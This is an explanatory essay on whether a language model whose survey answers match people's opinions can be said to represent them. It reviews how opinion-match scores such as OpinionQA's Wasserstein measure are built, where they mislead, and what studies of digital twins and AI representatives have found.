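# Does matching someone's survey answers mean a model represents their interests?

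## What is being claimed when a model is said to represent someone?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue any text it is given, called the prompt, so it can answer questions in ordinary words. Opinion polls consist of such questions, so researchers can poll a model almost as easily as they can poll a person. Since the early 2020s, many have done so and compared the model's answers with people's answers. The measured closeness between the two is the *opinion match*. Researchers often describe a model with a high match as representing those people, or being aligned with them, and a model with a low match as misrepresenting them. Whether a match supports such a description depends on what "represents" means, and the word can mean at least three different things.

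Suppose a pollster telephones Ruth, a 58-year-old Republican in Michigan who keeps the books for a firm that makes kitchen cabinets. The pollster asks whether tariffs on foreign goods should go up, come down or stay as they are. A tariff, as Prasad (2026) explains in *Fiscal and Economic Effects of Tariffs*, is a tax on imported goods, which a government may impose to raise revenue, to protect domestic industries or to retaliate against another country. Ruth answers that tariffs should go up. Someone then puts the same question to a language model, and the model's answer is also that they should go up. On the strength of this agreement one might claim any of the following:

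1. The model's *default answers*, those it gives when the prompt contains nothing about whom to speak for, resemble the answers of Ruth's group (Republicans, say).
2. A model that has information about Ruth predicts the answers she would give.
3. A model acts on Ruth's behalf, by voting, arguing or deciding for her.

Call these resemblance, prediction and action. Each can hold while the next fails.

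### Resemblance without prediction

Much of the research that describes models as aligned or misaligned with a public is about groups. It follows the approach of Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), who built a dataset called OpinionQA from American poll questions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They asked developers to use it as a probe and not as a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which developers compare models and try to improve them). In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) applied the method to surveys from twelve Asian countries and territories. They compared the probability a model gives each answer option with the share of respondents who chose it, and called the resulting score "representativeness". The models came fairly close to public opinion on broad social issues but did much worse on religion, especially for the views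 of minorities.

Other researchers use *steering*, which means adding facts about a person or group to the prompt so that the model answers as that person or group would. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, gave three models 63 profiles, each specifying a country, sex, age group and level of education. They then measured how far the models' answers were from those of real people who fitted the profile, a distance they call misalignment. The largest they found for any model and country was between Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, and Chinese respondents. They also warn that a model that misrepresents a group's values could, in some settings, lead to discrimination against its members, which is a claim about how people fare and not only about how closely two sets of answers agree.

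Now take Ruth's question. YouGov's *Tariffs* (2025), a survey of 1,138 adult citizens, found that 28% of Republicans wanted tariffs increased, 38% wanted them kept the same, 17% wanted them decreased and 17% were not sure. Imagine a model whose default answers reproduce these proportions exactly. Its opinion match with Republicans on this question is perfect. Yet its likeliest answer is that tariffs should stay the same, which is wrong about Ruth, and if it draws its answers at random in those proportions it will agree with her 28 times in a hundred. It does no better with Republicans in general. The chance that one such draw agrees with the answer of a randomly chosen Republican is

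0.28² + 0.38² + 0.17² + 0.17² ≈ 0.28.

So a model that perfectly matches the group's distribution of answers is still wrong about most of its members most of the time. The model in the story, by contrast, agreed with Ruth, but if it always answers that tariffs should go up, it matches Republicans as a group poorly, because 72% of them gave a different answer.

A match on many questions does not remove the difficulty, because a person's answers are also related to one another. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found that high average agreement with human data does not guarantee that a model's answers relate to one another as people's do. In the tariff case, Manak's *What Americans Really Think About Trade and Tariffs* reports a January 2026 poll in which 51% of Republicans regarded a tariff as a fee that foreigners pay. A model might reproduce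 that share, and the share who want tariffs raised, and still be wrong about which people hold each view.

To predict Ruth's answers, then, a model needs information about Ruth, and her demographic profile may not help much. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an analysis by Hu and Collier in which traits such as gender, age and education accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's judgements on most subjective tasks. Fuller information can improve predictions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gudiño and colleagues in which models predicted individuals' policy choices more accurately than those individuals' political orientation did. In principle, a model that had interviewed Ruth at length could correctly predict her answer on tariffs and most of her other answers.

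### Prediction without action

Suppose a model accurately predicts Ruth's survey answers. That alone does nothing for her. The pollster may want the model to save the cost of telephoning her. An association of importers may want it to find the advertisement most likely to turn her against tariffs, in which case more accurate predictions would serve the importers better. An accurate model of a person can be used for any purpose, including ones that person would reject.

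A model can also act for someone without resembling them. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked four models for their default positions on five topics where experts largely agree, including the benefits of free trade, and every model sided with the experts. A model with those defaults could still write a submission in favour of higher tariffs if Ruth told it to, much as a lawyer can argue a case they would not have chosen.

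An *AI representative* is a model that speaks, votes or decides on behalf of a particular person. Anthis and colleagues trace the idea through proposals for "e-democracy" in 2005, "deliberationware" in 2007 and "augmented democracy" in 2019, the last of which would give each citizen a digital twin to take part in politics for them. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) applies the idea to shareholder votes. Working systems now exist. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes one, a public platform where agents deliberate for absent users.

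Anthis and colleagues built a system and tested it with 746 people. An agent interviewed each participant about AI safety and then argued on their behalf in a discussion among agents, which ended in a budget divided among four priorities. Participants also tried joining the discussion themselves and giving their views to a single model that wrote the budget. They preferred the agents to the single model, and most of them preferred taking part themselves to either. The agents closed 68% of the gap between the single model and direct participation in reported satisfaction, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

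An earlier stage of the same work bears more directly on the difference between predicting someone's answers and acting for them. In 5,947 discussions using simulated people instead of real ones, the researchers measured each agent's influence by how far the budget its person wanted overlapped with the one the group adopted. The score was 100 if the two were identical and 0 if they funded nothing in common. Agents had more influence when they spoke later, or when their instructions told them to write at length, be less cooperative or name figures. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the rest, and those running on Mistral Large had less. Two agents that predict their person's answers equally well could therefore get quite different results, though a test of prediction alone would score them the same.

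### What an AI representative would be acting on

Suppose the government holds a public consultation on tariffs and Ruth sends an AI representative. Whether it acts well or badly for her depends on what about Ruth its actions are supposed to fit, and there are several candidates, including her preferences and her interests. The literature moves between these rather freely. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes a scenario in which agents that know their users' preferences attend lawmaking processes for them, and concludes that the law would become "more aligned with the actual interests of people in society". That conclusion about interests needs a further argument, because the premise is about preferences.

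Ruth's *stated opinion* is the answer she gave the pollster, with whatever information she had at the time. She was asked one question, in one wording, and said tariffs should go up. *Tariffs* (Newport, Fufunan and colleagues, 2026), a review of American polling, holds that no single poll question can capture what the public thinks about tariffs, and presumably none can capture what Ruth thinks either.

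Her *considered opinion* is the answer she gives, or would give, after learning about the question and weighing arguments on several sides. There is some evidence of what people like her conclude after doing this. For the Program for Public Consultation's *In Swing States Majorities of Rs and Ds Oppose Raising All Tariffs* (2024), 4,675 adults read a briefing on trade and arguments for and against each proposal before they answered. Experts on different sides had checked the material. Nationally, 60% of the Republicans then preferred to keep tariffs low with countries that follow the trade rules, rather than raise tariffs on all imports to between 10 and 20 percent. *Opposition to Raising Tariffs Increases as People Get More Information* (2025), by Lewitus and Kull of the same programme, compares its national result, 31% in favour of the increase, with a poll two months later in which 52%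 of Americans supported "new tariffs" that the question did not explain. It attributes the difference to information. That may well be right, but the two polls asked different people different questions, and neither shows that any particular person changed their mind.

What Ruth would think after studying tariffs properly is an open question, and we can't settle it by noting what economists think. *Can Evidence-Based Information Shift Preferences Towards Trade Policy?* (Alfaro, Chen and Chor, 2026) reports experiments on about 18,000 Americans between 2018 and 2022, who were randomly assigned short summaries of economic research to read. People who read that imports from China had reduced manufacturing jobs became more protectionist, as one would expect. But so did people who read that trade had added jobs overall, that it had lowered prices, or that tariffs had raised them. Their shift was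 a third to a half as large, and politically engaged Republicans were one of the groups behind it. Reading a paragraph and a chart isn't the same as weighing arguments on several sides, so these answers aren't carefully considered opinions either. They do show that a fact in favour of free trade can make someone like Ruth more protectionist.

Ruth's *interest* is what is good for her or advances her aims, whether or not she says so in a survey. In this case, it depends on how tariffs affect her life. In August 2026 the Yale Budget Lab estimated that US tariffs cost the typical household more than $1,000 a year, according to ABC News' *Tariffs will cost US households over $1,000 a year* (2026). But Ruth's household is not typical. If a tariff on imported cabinets keeps her employer in business, it may be worth far more to her than it costs. If the firm buys its hinges and plywood abroad, she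 may face higher prices in shops and also lose income when the firm cuts her hours.

Ruth's interests may include more than money. She might want her town to keep its factories and be willing to pay for that, and on some accounts of what an interest is, a policy that leaves her poorer could then still serve her. She could want this while knowing that tariffs raise prices. In a January 2026 poll by YouGov (2026), majorities of both Democrats and Republicans said that tariffs had raised the prices they paid. Whether tariffs serve her interests depends on which theory of interests is used.

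A person's stated opinion, considered opinion and interests can differ. Ruth might tell a pollster that tariffs should go up, decide after a week of study that they should stay where they are, and have a job that depends on an increase. An AI representative that argued for higher tariffs would express her stated opinion, contradict her considered opinion, and happen to protect her income.

Opinion match is based only on stated opinions. Fulay and colleagues observe that much of the work on AI representation treats the preferences people express, for instance in survey responses, as the ground truth for grading a model. In January 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 8,512 members of its American Trends Panel, the source of the polls Santurkar and colleagues used, about the Trump administration's substantial tariff increases, and 60% disapproved. Grading a model on that question would mean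 comparing it with the answers those people gave in one week of January, based on whatever they knew about tariffs at the time.

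## How is the match between a model's answers and people's answers scored?

The usual method comes from Santurkar and colleagues. Their OpinionQA dataset contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls, on topics that include guns, health and personal relationships, along with the answers that thousands of Americans gave. Pew also records details such as respondents' age, party and religion. Santurkar and colleagues used these details to calculate what share of each of 60 groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people over 65, chose each option, as well as the share of the whole sample that did.

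A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text and then picking one. Santurkar and colleagues used these probabilities in place of counts of respondents. They showed each model a question with its options lettered A, B, C and so on, and recorded the probability that the model would write each letter next. They left out the option of refusing to answer and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 1. If A's rescaled probability is 0.4, the model is treated as a population in which 40% of people answered A.

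### The score on one question

Adding up the differences between the two sets of shares option by option ignores the order of the options. Suppose everyone in a poll worries "a great deal" about something, one model always answers "a fair amount", and another always answers "not at all". This method would score both models as equally wrong because neither ever gives the people's answer, even though the first model is closer to it.

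Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that would turn one set of shares into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two options counts for twice as much as moving them by one. With N options, numbered 1 to N, the distance is at most N − 1, which happens when all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's probability is at the other. The score for a question is

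1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the distance. The opinion match is the average over all the questions, and a score of 1 means that the shares are identical.

Suppose a question about raising tariffs has four options, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose". People's answers divide 40/30/20/10 percent across the options, and the model's divide 10/20/30/40. Czolgowski and Iyasele calculate W by keeping a running total of each set of shares, starting from the first option, and adding up the gaps between the two totals at each option. The people's totals are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and the model's are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 (both then reach 1). So W = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.0, and the score is 1 − 1.0/3 ≈ 0.67.

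That is a flattering number for a model that has public opinion backwards. It looks worse beside some other models that one could score on the same question:

| Model's answers (%) | W | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 40/30/20/10, the same as people's | 0 | 1.00 |
| 25/25/25/25, uniformly at random | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 10/20/30/40, people's shares reversed | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 100/0/0/0, always people's commonest answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |
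| 0/0/0/100, always people's rarest answer | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A model that answers at random, and so reflects nobody's opinion, scores 0.83. A model that always gives the most popular answer scores no better than the model that reverses everything. No model can score below 0.33 on this question, so the range of possible scores is much narrower than it looks. A score of 0.8 means little without knowing what random answers would score on the same questions.

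The formula also treats every step between neighbouring options as the same size. Moving from "somewhat favour" to "somewhat oppose" counts the same as moving from "strongly favour" to "somewhat favour", although only the first move changes sides. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) advises caution with the Wasserstein distance because the options are ordered but not necessarily equally spaced.

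### What OpinionQA found

Santurkar and colleagues used the score to define three measures. *Representativeness* is the score of a model's default answers against those of either the whole American public or one group. *Steerability* is the model's score against a group after steering it towards that group. *Consistency* is the share of topics on which the model's best-matching group is the same as its best-matching group overall.

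"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. On representativeness, all 60 groups were closer to the general public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Models trained only on internet text best matched moderates and people on lower incomes. OpenAI's models that were further trained on human feedback best matched people who were liberal, well educated and well off.

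These scores can be hard to interpret because a model can lean towards a group and still match it less well than another model does. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with the very conservative, while ada, an older and simpler OpenAI model, scored 0.798 and 0.811. Text-davinci-003 scored lower because it usually put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, like the model in the fourth row of the table. When Santurkar and colleagues compared it with each group's most common answers instead of the full spread of answers, it came close to liberals and moderates. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%, which they describe as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

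"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" tests steerability, or how well a model can be prompted to answer like a given group, using 22 groups and 500 contentious questions. The prompt identified the group through an earlier survey answer (such as the person's party), a short biography, or an instruction to pretend to be a member. Even when the best of the three prompts was used for each question, most models improved only modestly, and the gaps between groups remained. Models' consistency across topics ranged from 0.39 to 0.62, and even text-davinci-003 gave answers closer to those of conservatives on religion.

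"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" recommends using OpinionQA as a probe rather than a benchmark because a higher score isn't always better. A model can raise its score with a group by matching that group's racist views. No model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, so a higher score with one party may mean a lower score with the other. The paper also raises the concern that highly steerable models could create echo chambers.

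All nine models are long out of date, but the lean in default answers has lasted. *POW* (2025) found that most models still take left and liberal positions when the prompt specifies no role, and that later models from most providers do so more than earlier ones. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) scored GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, with the same formula and got 0.709 for Democrats and 0.662 for Republicans. Steering has improved more. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), giving a model a persona brought its answer shares closer to those of every group tested except liberals, but made its answers less varied. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models on survey results (training them further on those results) cut the Wasserstein distance to groups by 32–46% compared with the best alternatives.

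### Reading the answers off the model

The score depends on how researchers extract the model's shares, as well as on the order of the options. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three methods: reading the probabilities of the answer letters, as OpinionQA does; having the model write 30 answers in a row, as if it were sampling members of the group; and asking it directly for the percentages. The paper measured error by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the group's, so a lower score means a closer match.

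When Meister and colleagues steered GPT-4 towards various groups, its average error was 0.55 measured by the letter probabilities, 0.28 by the written sequence and 0.23 by the stated percentages. Giving every option equal probability produces an error of 0.36, so GPT-4 did worse than an even spread by the first method and clearly better by the other two. They found the same pattern with a biased coin. Even when the prompt stated the coin's bias, the probabilities of the letters for heads and tails were badly wrong, while the stated percentages were much closer. A poor score from letter probabilities may therefore be weak evidence of what a model has learned about a group.

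OpinionQA also covers only Americans. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They compared the answers of a model from the AI company Anthropic with the shares of people in each country who chose each option. Their score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which doesn't depend on the order of the options. On the tariff question above, the score is about 0.61 for the reversed model and 0.80 for the random one (with logarithms to base 2), so scores from the two datasets aren't interchangeable.

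By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages. Asking it how someone from Russia would respond brought its answers closer to Russians' answers overall, but it overstated how common some views were. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked to answer as a Russian.

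### Covering views, following a view and matching shares

A developer might want a model to handle disagreement among people in different ways. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguished three such ways. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

- *Overton pluralism* means covering the range of reasonable views. The model sets out the case for expanding the streets broadly, for expanding them with exemptions and for keeping things as they are, and the test is whether it has left out a position that people hold.
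- *Steerable pluralism* means following a specified perspective. Someone tells the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the test is whether its answer follows that priority.
- *Distributional pluralism* means matching a population's shares. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the model should choose those answers in those proportions.

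*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used distributional tests. The Wasserstein score suits that kind of test but suits the other kinds less well. If Ruth asked a model about tariffs and it laid out the main positions fairly, it would cover the range of views but give no answer that the formula could score. OpinionQA's measure of steerability is a hybrid, because the model is told to speak for a group and then scored on whether its answers are split in the same proportions as the group's. A model that consistently argued one Republican position well would score badly when told to speak for Republicans.

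Most of the evidence concerns steering and matching shares. Among 29 studies that met their criteria, Wu and Bodhwani counted 4 tests of whether a model covers the range of views, 16 of steering and 18 of matching shares. They counted a study once for each kind of test it ran.

Matching shares also requires deciding whose shares to match. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size and a question with two options, A and B. In the first group 80% of people choose A, and in the second 20% do, so half of the whole population chooses A. Now take a model that has the groups the wrong way round and gives A a probability of 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Its total is also half:

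0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5.

The model scores a perfect 1 against the population under the OpinionQA formula, but only 0.4 against either group, because its distance from each is 0.6. The errors cancel exactly, so no amount of data about the population as a whole would reveal them.

This is mathematically possible, but Wu and Bodhwani did not observe it in a model. A more common error seems to be exaggerating differences between groups. When Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents, the totals were reasonable but the differences between groups were far too large. Political leaning explains about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but it explained up to about 67% in the models' answers.

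Scoring each group separately would catch both errors. But it could still miss errors within a group, for example if a model swaps the opinions of Republicans who work in manufacturing with those of Republicans who don't. Ruling out such errors altogether requires comparing the model with people one at a time.

### Matching one person

Ruth gave one answer, so there are no shares to match. For individuals, researchers instead ask a model to predict each person's answers and measure how often it is right, or how close it comes. The tariff poll showed that a model can match a group's shares and still be wrong about most of its members. Tests of real models also show that the two kinds of accuracy can differ. Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSurvey*, tested the small open model Mistral-7B with a few examples in its prompt, and again after fine-tuning on survey data. Its distance from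 groups' shares hardly changed (from 0.302 to 0.297), but the proportion of individuals' attitudes it predicted correctly rose from 40% to 57%.

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to model individuals. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of 1,052 Americans about their lives and views. The researchers put each transcript into a model's prompt and had the model answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would. The model gave the person's own answer 68.85% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their answers 81.25% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the often-quoted 85%. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and ideology reached 71% by the same measure.

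How good 85% is depends on how well one can guess people's answers without knowing anything about them. A November 2026 revision of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, includes that comparison. The last column below shows how much of the gap each method closes between always guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Distance covered |
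|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer to each question | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and earlier surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| The same, with a model fine-tuned on participants' answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

Always guessing the most common answer would score about 75% on the original measure (59.3 divided by 79.5). Using demographics barely improves on that score, while using an interview improves on it a lot.

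Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, called that model the person's digital twin, and put new questions to both in 19 studies. Their accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. For example, predicting 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only the person's demographics, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between twins' and people's answers to a given question averaged 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting who would answer higher than whom.

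Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) explain in *Item-Mean Surrogates* how a model's predictions can be fairly accurate overall but capture little about any individual. If most people answer close to the average, predicting the average for everyone gives small errors. In each of four datasets, that prediction beat the models by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. Individuals differ in how their answers depart from the average. Some of that is chance, but in the dataset where people answered the same questions twice, 61% of the variation in these departures was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, as when someone with generally moderate opinions cares strongly about tariffs. The model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while a person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered roughly a quarter.

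Ahn and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can improve the match with a group while worsening the match with individuals. In one dataset, it widened the spread of a model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the spread among people, as a developer who wanted realistic shares of answers would hope. But the proportion of the variation that the model captured through people's question-specific views fell from 4.3% to 1.7%.

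Some of these failures may come from the information given to the models, not the models themselves. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 14 models short profiles of Lithuanian employees, listing facts such as age, education and position, and asked how each employee would answer questions about work. All of the models predicted individuals' answers worse than the frequencies of other employees' answers did. But a regression that used the same profiles improved on those frequencies by only 1.0%, so the profiles contained little useful information. Reorganizing richer information helps somewhat. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) sorted people's earlier answers into background, ways of deciding, and preferences and priorities. This raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, mostly because of the material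 on preferences and priorities.

The revised study by Park and colleagues is the best evidence so far that a model can predict a particular person's answers, not just a generic person's. When the model had only demographics, its predictions agreed with the person 61% of the time and with a model that knew nothing about the person 75% of the time. When it also had the interview and surveys, it agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the other model 64% of the time. A model with that much material about Ruth would probably predict many of her survey answers correctly. The extra material did not improve predictions in economic games, where people chose how to divide or risk money.

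Park and colleagues point out that a model can predict individuals accurately and still give an inaccurate picture of the public. If every person has a 60% chance of favouring a policy, a model does best by predicting that everyone will favour it. It is then right for 60% of people, but its predictions together show unanimous support. Even with the interviews and surveys, the simulated answers had 87% of the spread of the participants' own answers.

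## Do the scores capture a stable opinion in the model?

An opinion match is informative about a model only if the model would give similar answers if the questions were asked slightly differently. The usual method takes the model's answers from the probabilities it assigns to the letters A, B, C and so on, and it isn't obvious that these depend mainly on the content of the options.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, checked this with questions about matters such as sex, health insurance and income, rather than opinions. They took 25 multiple-choice questions from the U.S. Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey and put them to 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using the OpinionQA method. A model has no sex or income, but if its answers reflect some population, they should look like that population's.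 The Bureau's data on about 3.2 million people provide the real share for each answer.

Americans split almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, while most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. Yet each model spread its probability about equally widely on both questions. Instead, every model favoured whichever option was labelled A, and the smaller models did so strongly. Swapping the two answers to the question about sex changed the population implied by GPT-2's answers from one with far too many men to one with far too many women.

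To remove this effect, the researchers asked each question with its options in every possible order, or in a sample of orders where there were too many, and averaged the results. For models trained only to predict text, the averages were almost exactly uniform, whatever the question. For models also trained to follow instructions, the averages were less uniform, but not consistently closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were still closer to uniform on 19 of the 25 questions.

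A uniform average can come from a model that always answers A, whatever the options say. In a question with four options, each option is labeled A in a quarter of the orders, so the average is 25/25/25/25, the same as for a population split evenly among the four.

### Why evenly divided groups look best represented

If a model's answers are spread evenly across the options, W in the scoring formula is the distance between a group's answers and an even spread. Any difference in score between two groups then comes entirely from the groups' answers, since the model has no view.

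In the tariff example, people whose answers split 40/30/20/10, from "strongly favour" to "strongly oppose", scored 0.83 with a random model. Mild opponents of tariffs, who split 10/20/30/40, would also score 0.83. Firm supporters, who split 70/20/10/0, have running totals of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 against the model's 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so W = 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.25 = 1.10 and the score is 0.63. A researcher who ranked the groups would conclude that the model represents mild supporters and mild opponents equally well and firm supporters less well, even though the model has no opinion about tariffs.

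Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found this pattern in the opinion polls behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. The more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models seemed to match it. This may explain why, in OpinionQA, the models trained only on internet text best matched moderates, people on lower incomes, Protestants and Catholics. These groups' answers are the most evenly spread in their respective categories. The answers of the over-65s and the widowed, whom the models matched poorly, are the least evenly spread.

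They suggest that the shift towards liberal, educated and wealthy people after training on human feedback could be an artefact too, but this is harder to accept. Text-davinci-003 usually gave almost all its probability to one option, so a uniform spread can't explain its scores (though which option it favoured may still have depended on the order), and later studies with other models and methods report the same lean. Even in their own results, the three chat models trained with the most computation broke the pattern before the order was randomised. The artefact explains the early results well for models without further training, but only partly, at best, for the rest.

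### Small changes in how the question is put

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used five later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to check three assumptions behind survey-based tests of "cultural alignment": that the match is a property of the model rather than the test (stability), that a match on some issues predicts a match on others (extrapolation), and that prompts can reliably make a model speak for a culture (steerability).

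To test stability, they asked 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation. They varied whether the options ran from most to least or least to most, and whether the model replied with a number or with the words of the option. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the same data. Reversing the order of the options could therefore change an answer by more than the typical difference between a country and the average across countries.

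They also tried a less direct test, in which models judged pairs of job cover letters. The letters in each pair had the same content but different tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Having the model give its reasons before its rating significantly changed its preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions tested. But preferences about "power distance", roughly how far people accept hierarchy, hardly moved under most of the changes.

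To test extrapolation, Khan and colleagues had models answer a 24-question survey as people from 65 countries. They sorted the countries into clusters using all six cultural dimensions, and then again using fewer. Clusters based on only one or two dimensions agreed with the full clusters little better than chance. The same was true of real people's answers, so the problem isn't specific to models. It is a good reason not to conclude from a model's answers on tariffs and immigration that it shares Republicans' outlook.

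The steering results look worse for the models. When models were simply told to answer as someone from a given country, the average distance between their answers and those of people there was 6.14 times the average distance between the answers of people in different countries. A prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions reduced the ratio to 1.94. On average, then, people from another country were a better guide to what, say, Nigerians think than a model told to answer as a Nigerian. Some of the distance may arise because GlobalOpinionQA contains only the share of people in each country who chose each answer, while the model gave a single answer.

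### Forced choices

Many tests also give the model no way to decline to choose. *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 paper by Mazeika and colleagues, reported that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that made it pick one of two outcomes. Khan and colleagues later asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint and also found a ranking. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it in every comparison, and the ranking disappeared.

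Forcing a model to pick an option can also hide how closely it matches a culture. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) used the World Values Survey and a survey of cultural dimensions, and found that models matched cultures more closely when they did not have to pick one. Like the other researchers, they found that reordering the options produced inconsistent answers.

### Matching the averages and missing the pattern

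Even with the wording fixed, researchers must decide how the model produces its answer. Libovický put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and varied two settings. The model either gave a score at once or reasoned first, and it either always took the likeliest next word ("greedy decoding") or drew words at random according to their probabilities ("sampling"). Libovický then measured the average squared gap between the model's answers and people's on a scale from 0 to 1. Some gaps between real populations give a sense of the scale:

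| Comparison | Average squared gap |
|---|---|
| Americans and Britons | 0.009 |
| Mistral and Americans, reasoning with sampling | 0.022 |
| Germans and Iranians | 0.069 |
| Mistral and Americans, reasoning with greedy decoding | 0.188 |

The same model is either about as close to Americans as one Western country is to another, or more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians, depending on one setting. Sampling gives the smaller gap, which is probably the fairer one because sampling is closer to how people use models. But the figure takes about 100 samples to settle, and most earlier studies drew between 1 and 10.

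But the setting that gave Mistral its best average also made its pattern of answers unlike that of humans. Libovický calculated how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were associated in each population, then measured how far apart the populations were on these results. The distance between pairs of human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while the distance between Mistral in this setting and Americans was 1.62, largely because Mistral's answers to different questions were too strongly associated.

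*Beyond Marginal Distributions* reports a similar trade-off between two ways of steering the small model Phi-3. One was a prompt assigning it a persona, and the other was OpinionGPT, a version fine-tuned on Reddit posts by members of particular groups. OpinionGPT came closer to the survey shares for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then examined which questions' answers rise and fall together from group to group, and correlated each model's pattern with the human one. The correlation was 0.09 for OpinionGPT and 0.16 for the persona prompt, compared with 0.999 between two random halves of the human data. After the researchers combined the questions into 12 broad topics, the persona prompt reached 0.24 and OpinionGPT fell to about zero. The exact figures shouldn't be relied on too heavily, because they come from one small model and the correlations use the average answers of only ten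 groups. Still, choosing the steering method by its match on single questions would have meant choosing the one that reproduced the relationships between questions less accurately.

### Do the answers predict what a model does?

Pollsters care about answers partly because people tend to act on them. Libovický gives the example of a man who says men should do their share of housework and votes for a party with a matching programme. A model, however, may endorse a value when asked and then write text that conflicts with it.

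Researchers first raised a version of this problem about the answers themselves. In 2024, Röttger and colleagues examined tests of models' politics in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. According to Khan and colleagues, the paper found that small changes in phrasing could shift a model's answers by more than the differences between the preferences being studied. *"My Answer Is C"*, from the same year, found that the letter a model gives the highest probability to may not match the answer it writes out in words.

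Economists distinguish between *stated preferences*, what someone says they would choose, and *revealed preferences*, what they do choose. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 24 models in *Mind the Gap* (not the paper of that name on Asian surveys). They asked each model to choose between pairs of 16 abstract values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and ranked the values by how often the model chose each one. They then made a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set such values against each other, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

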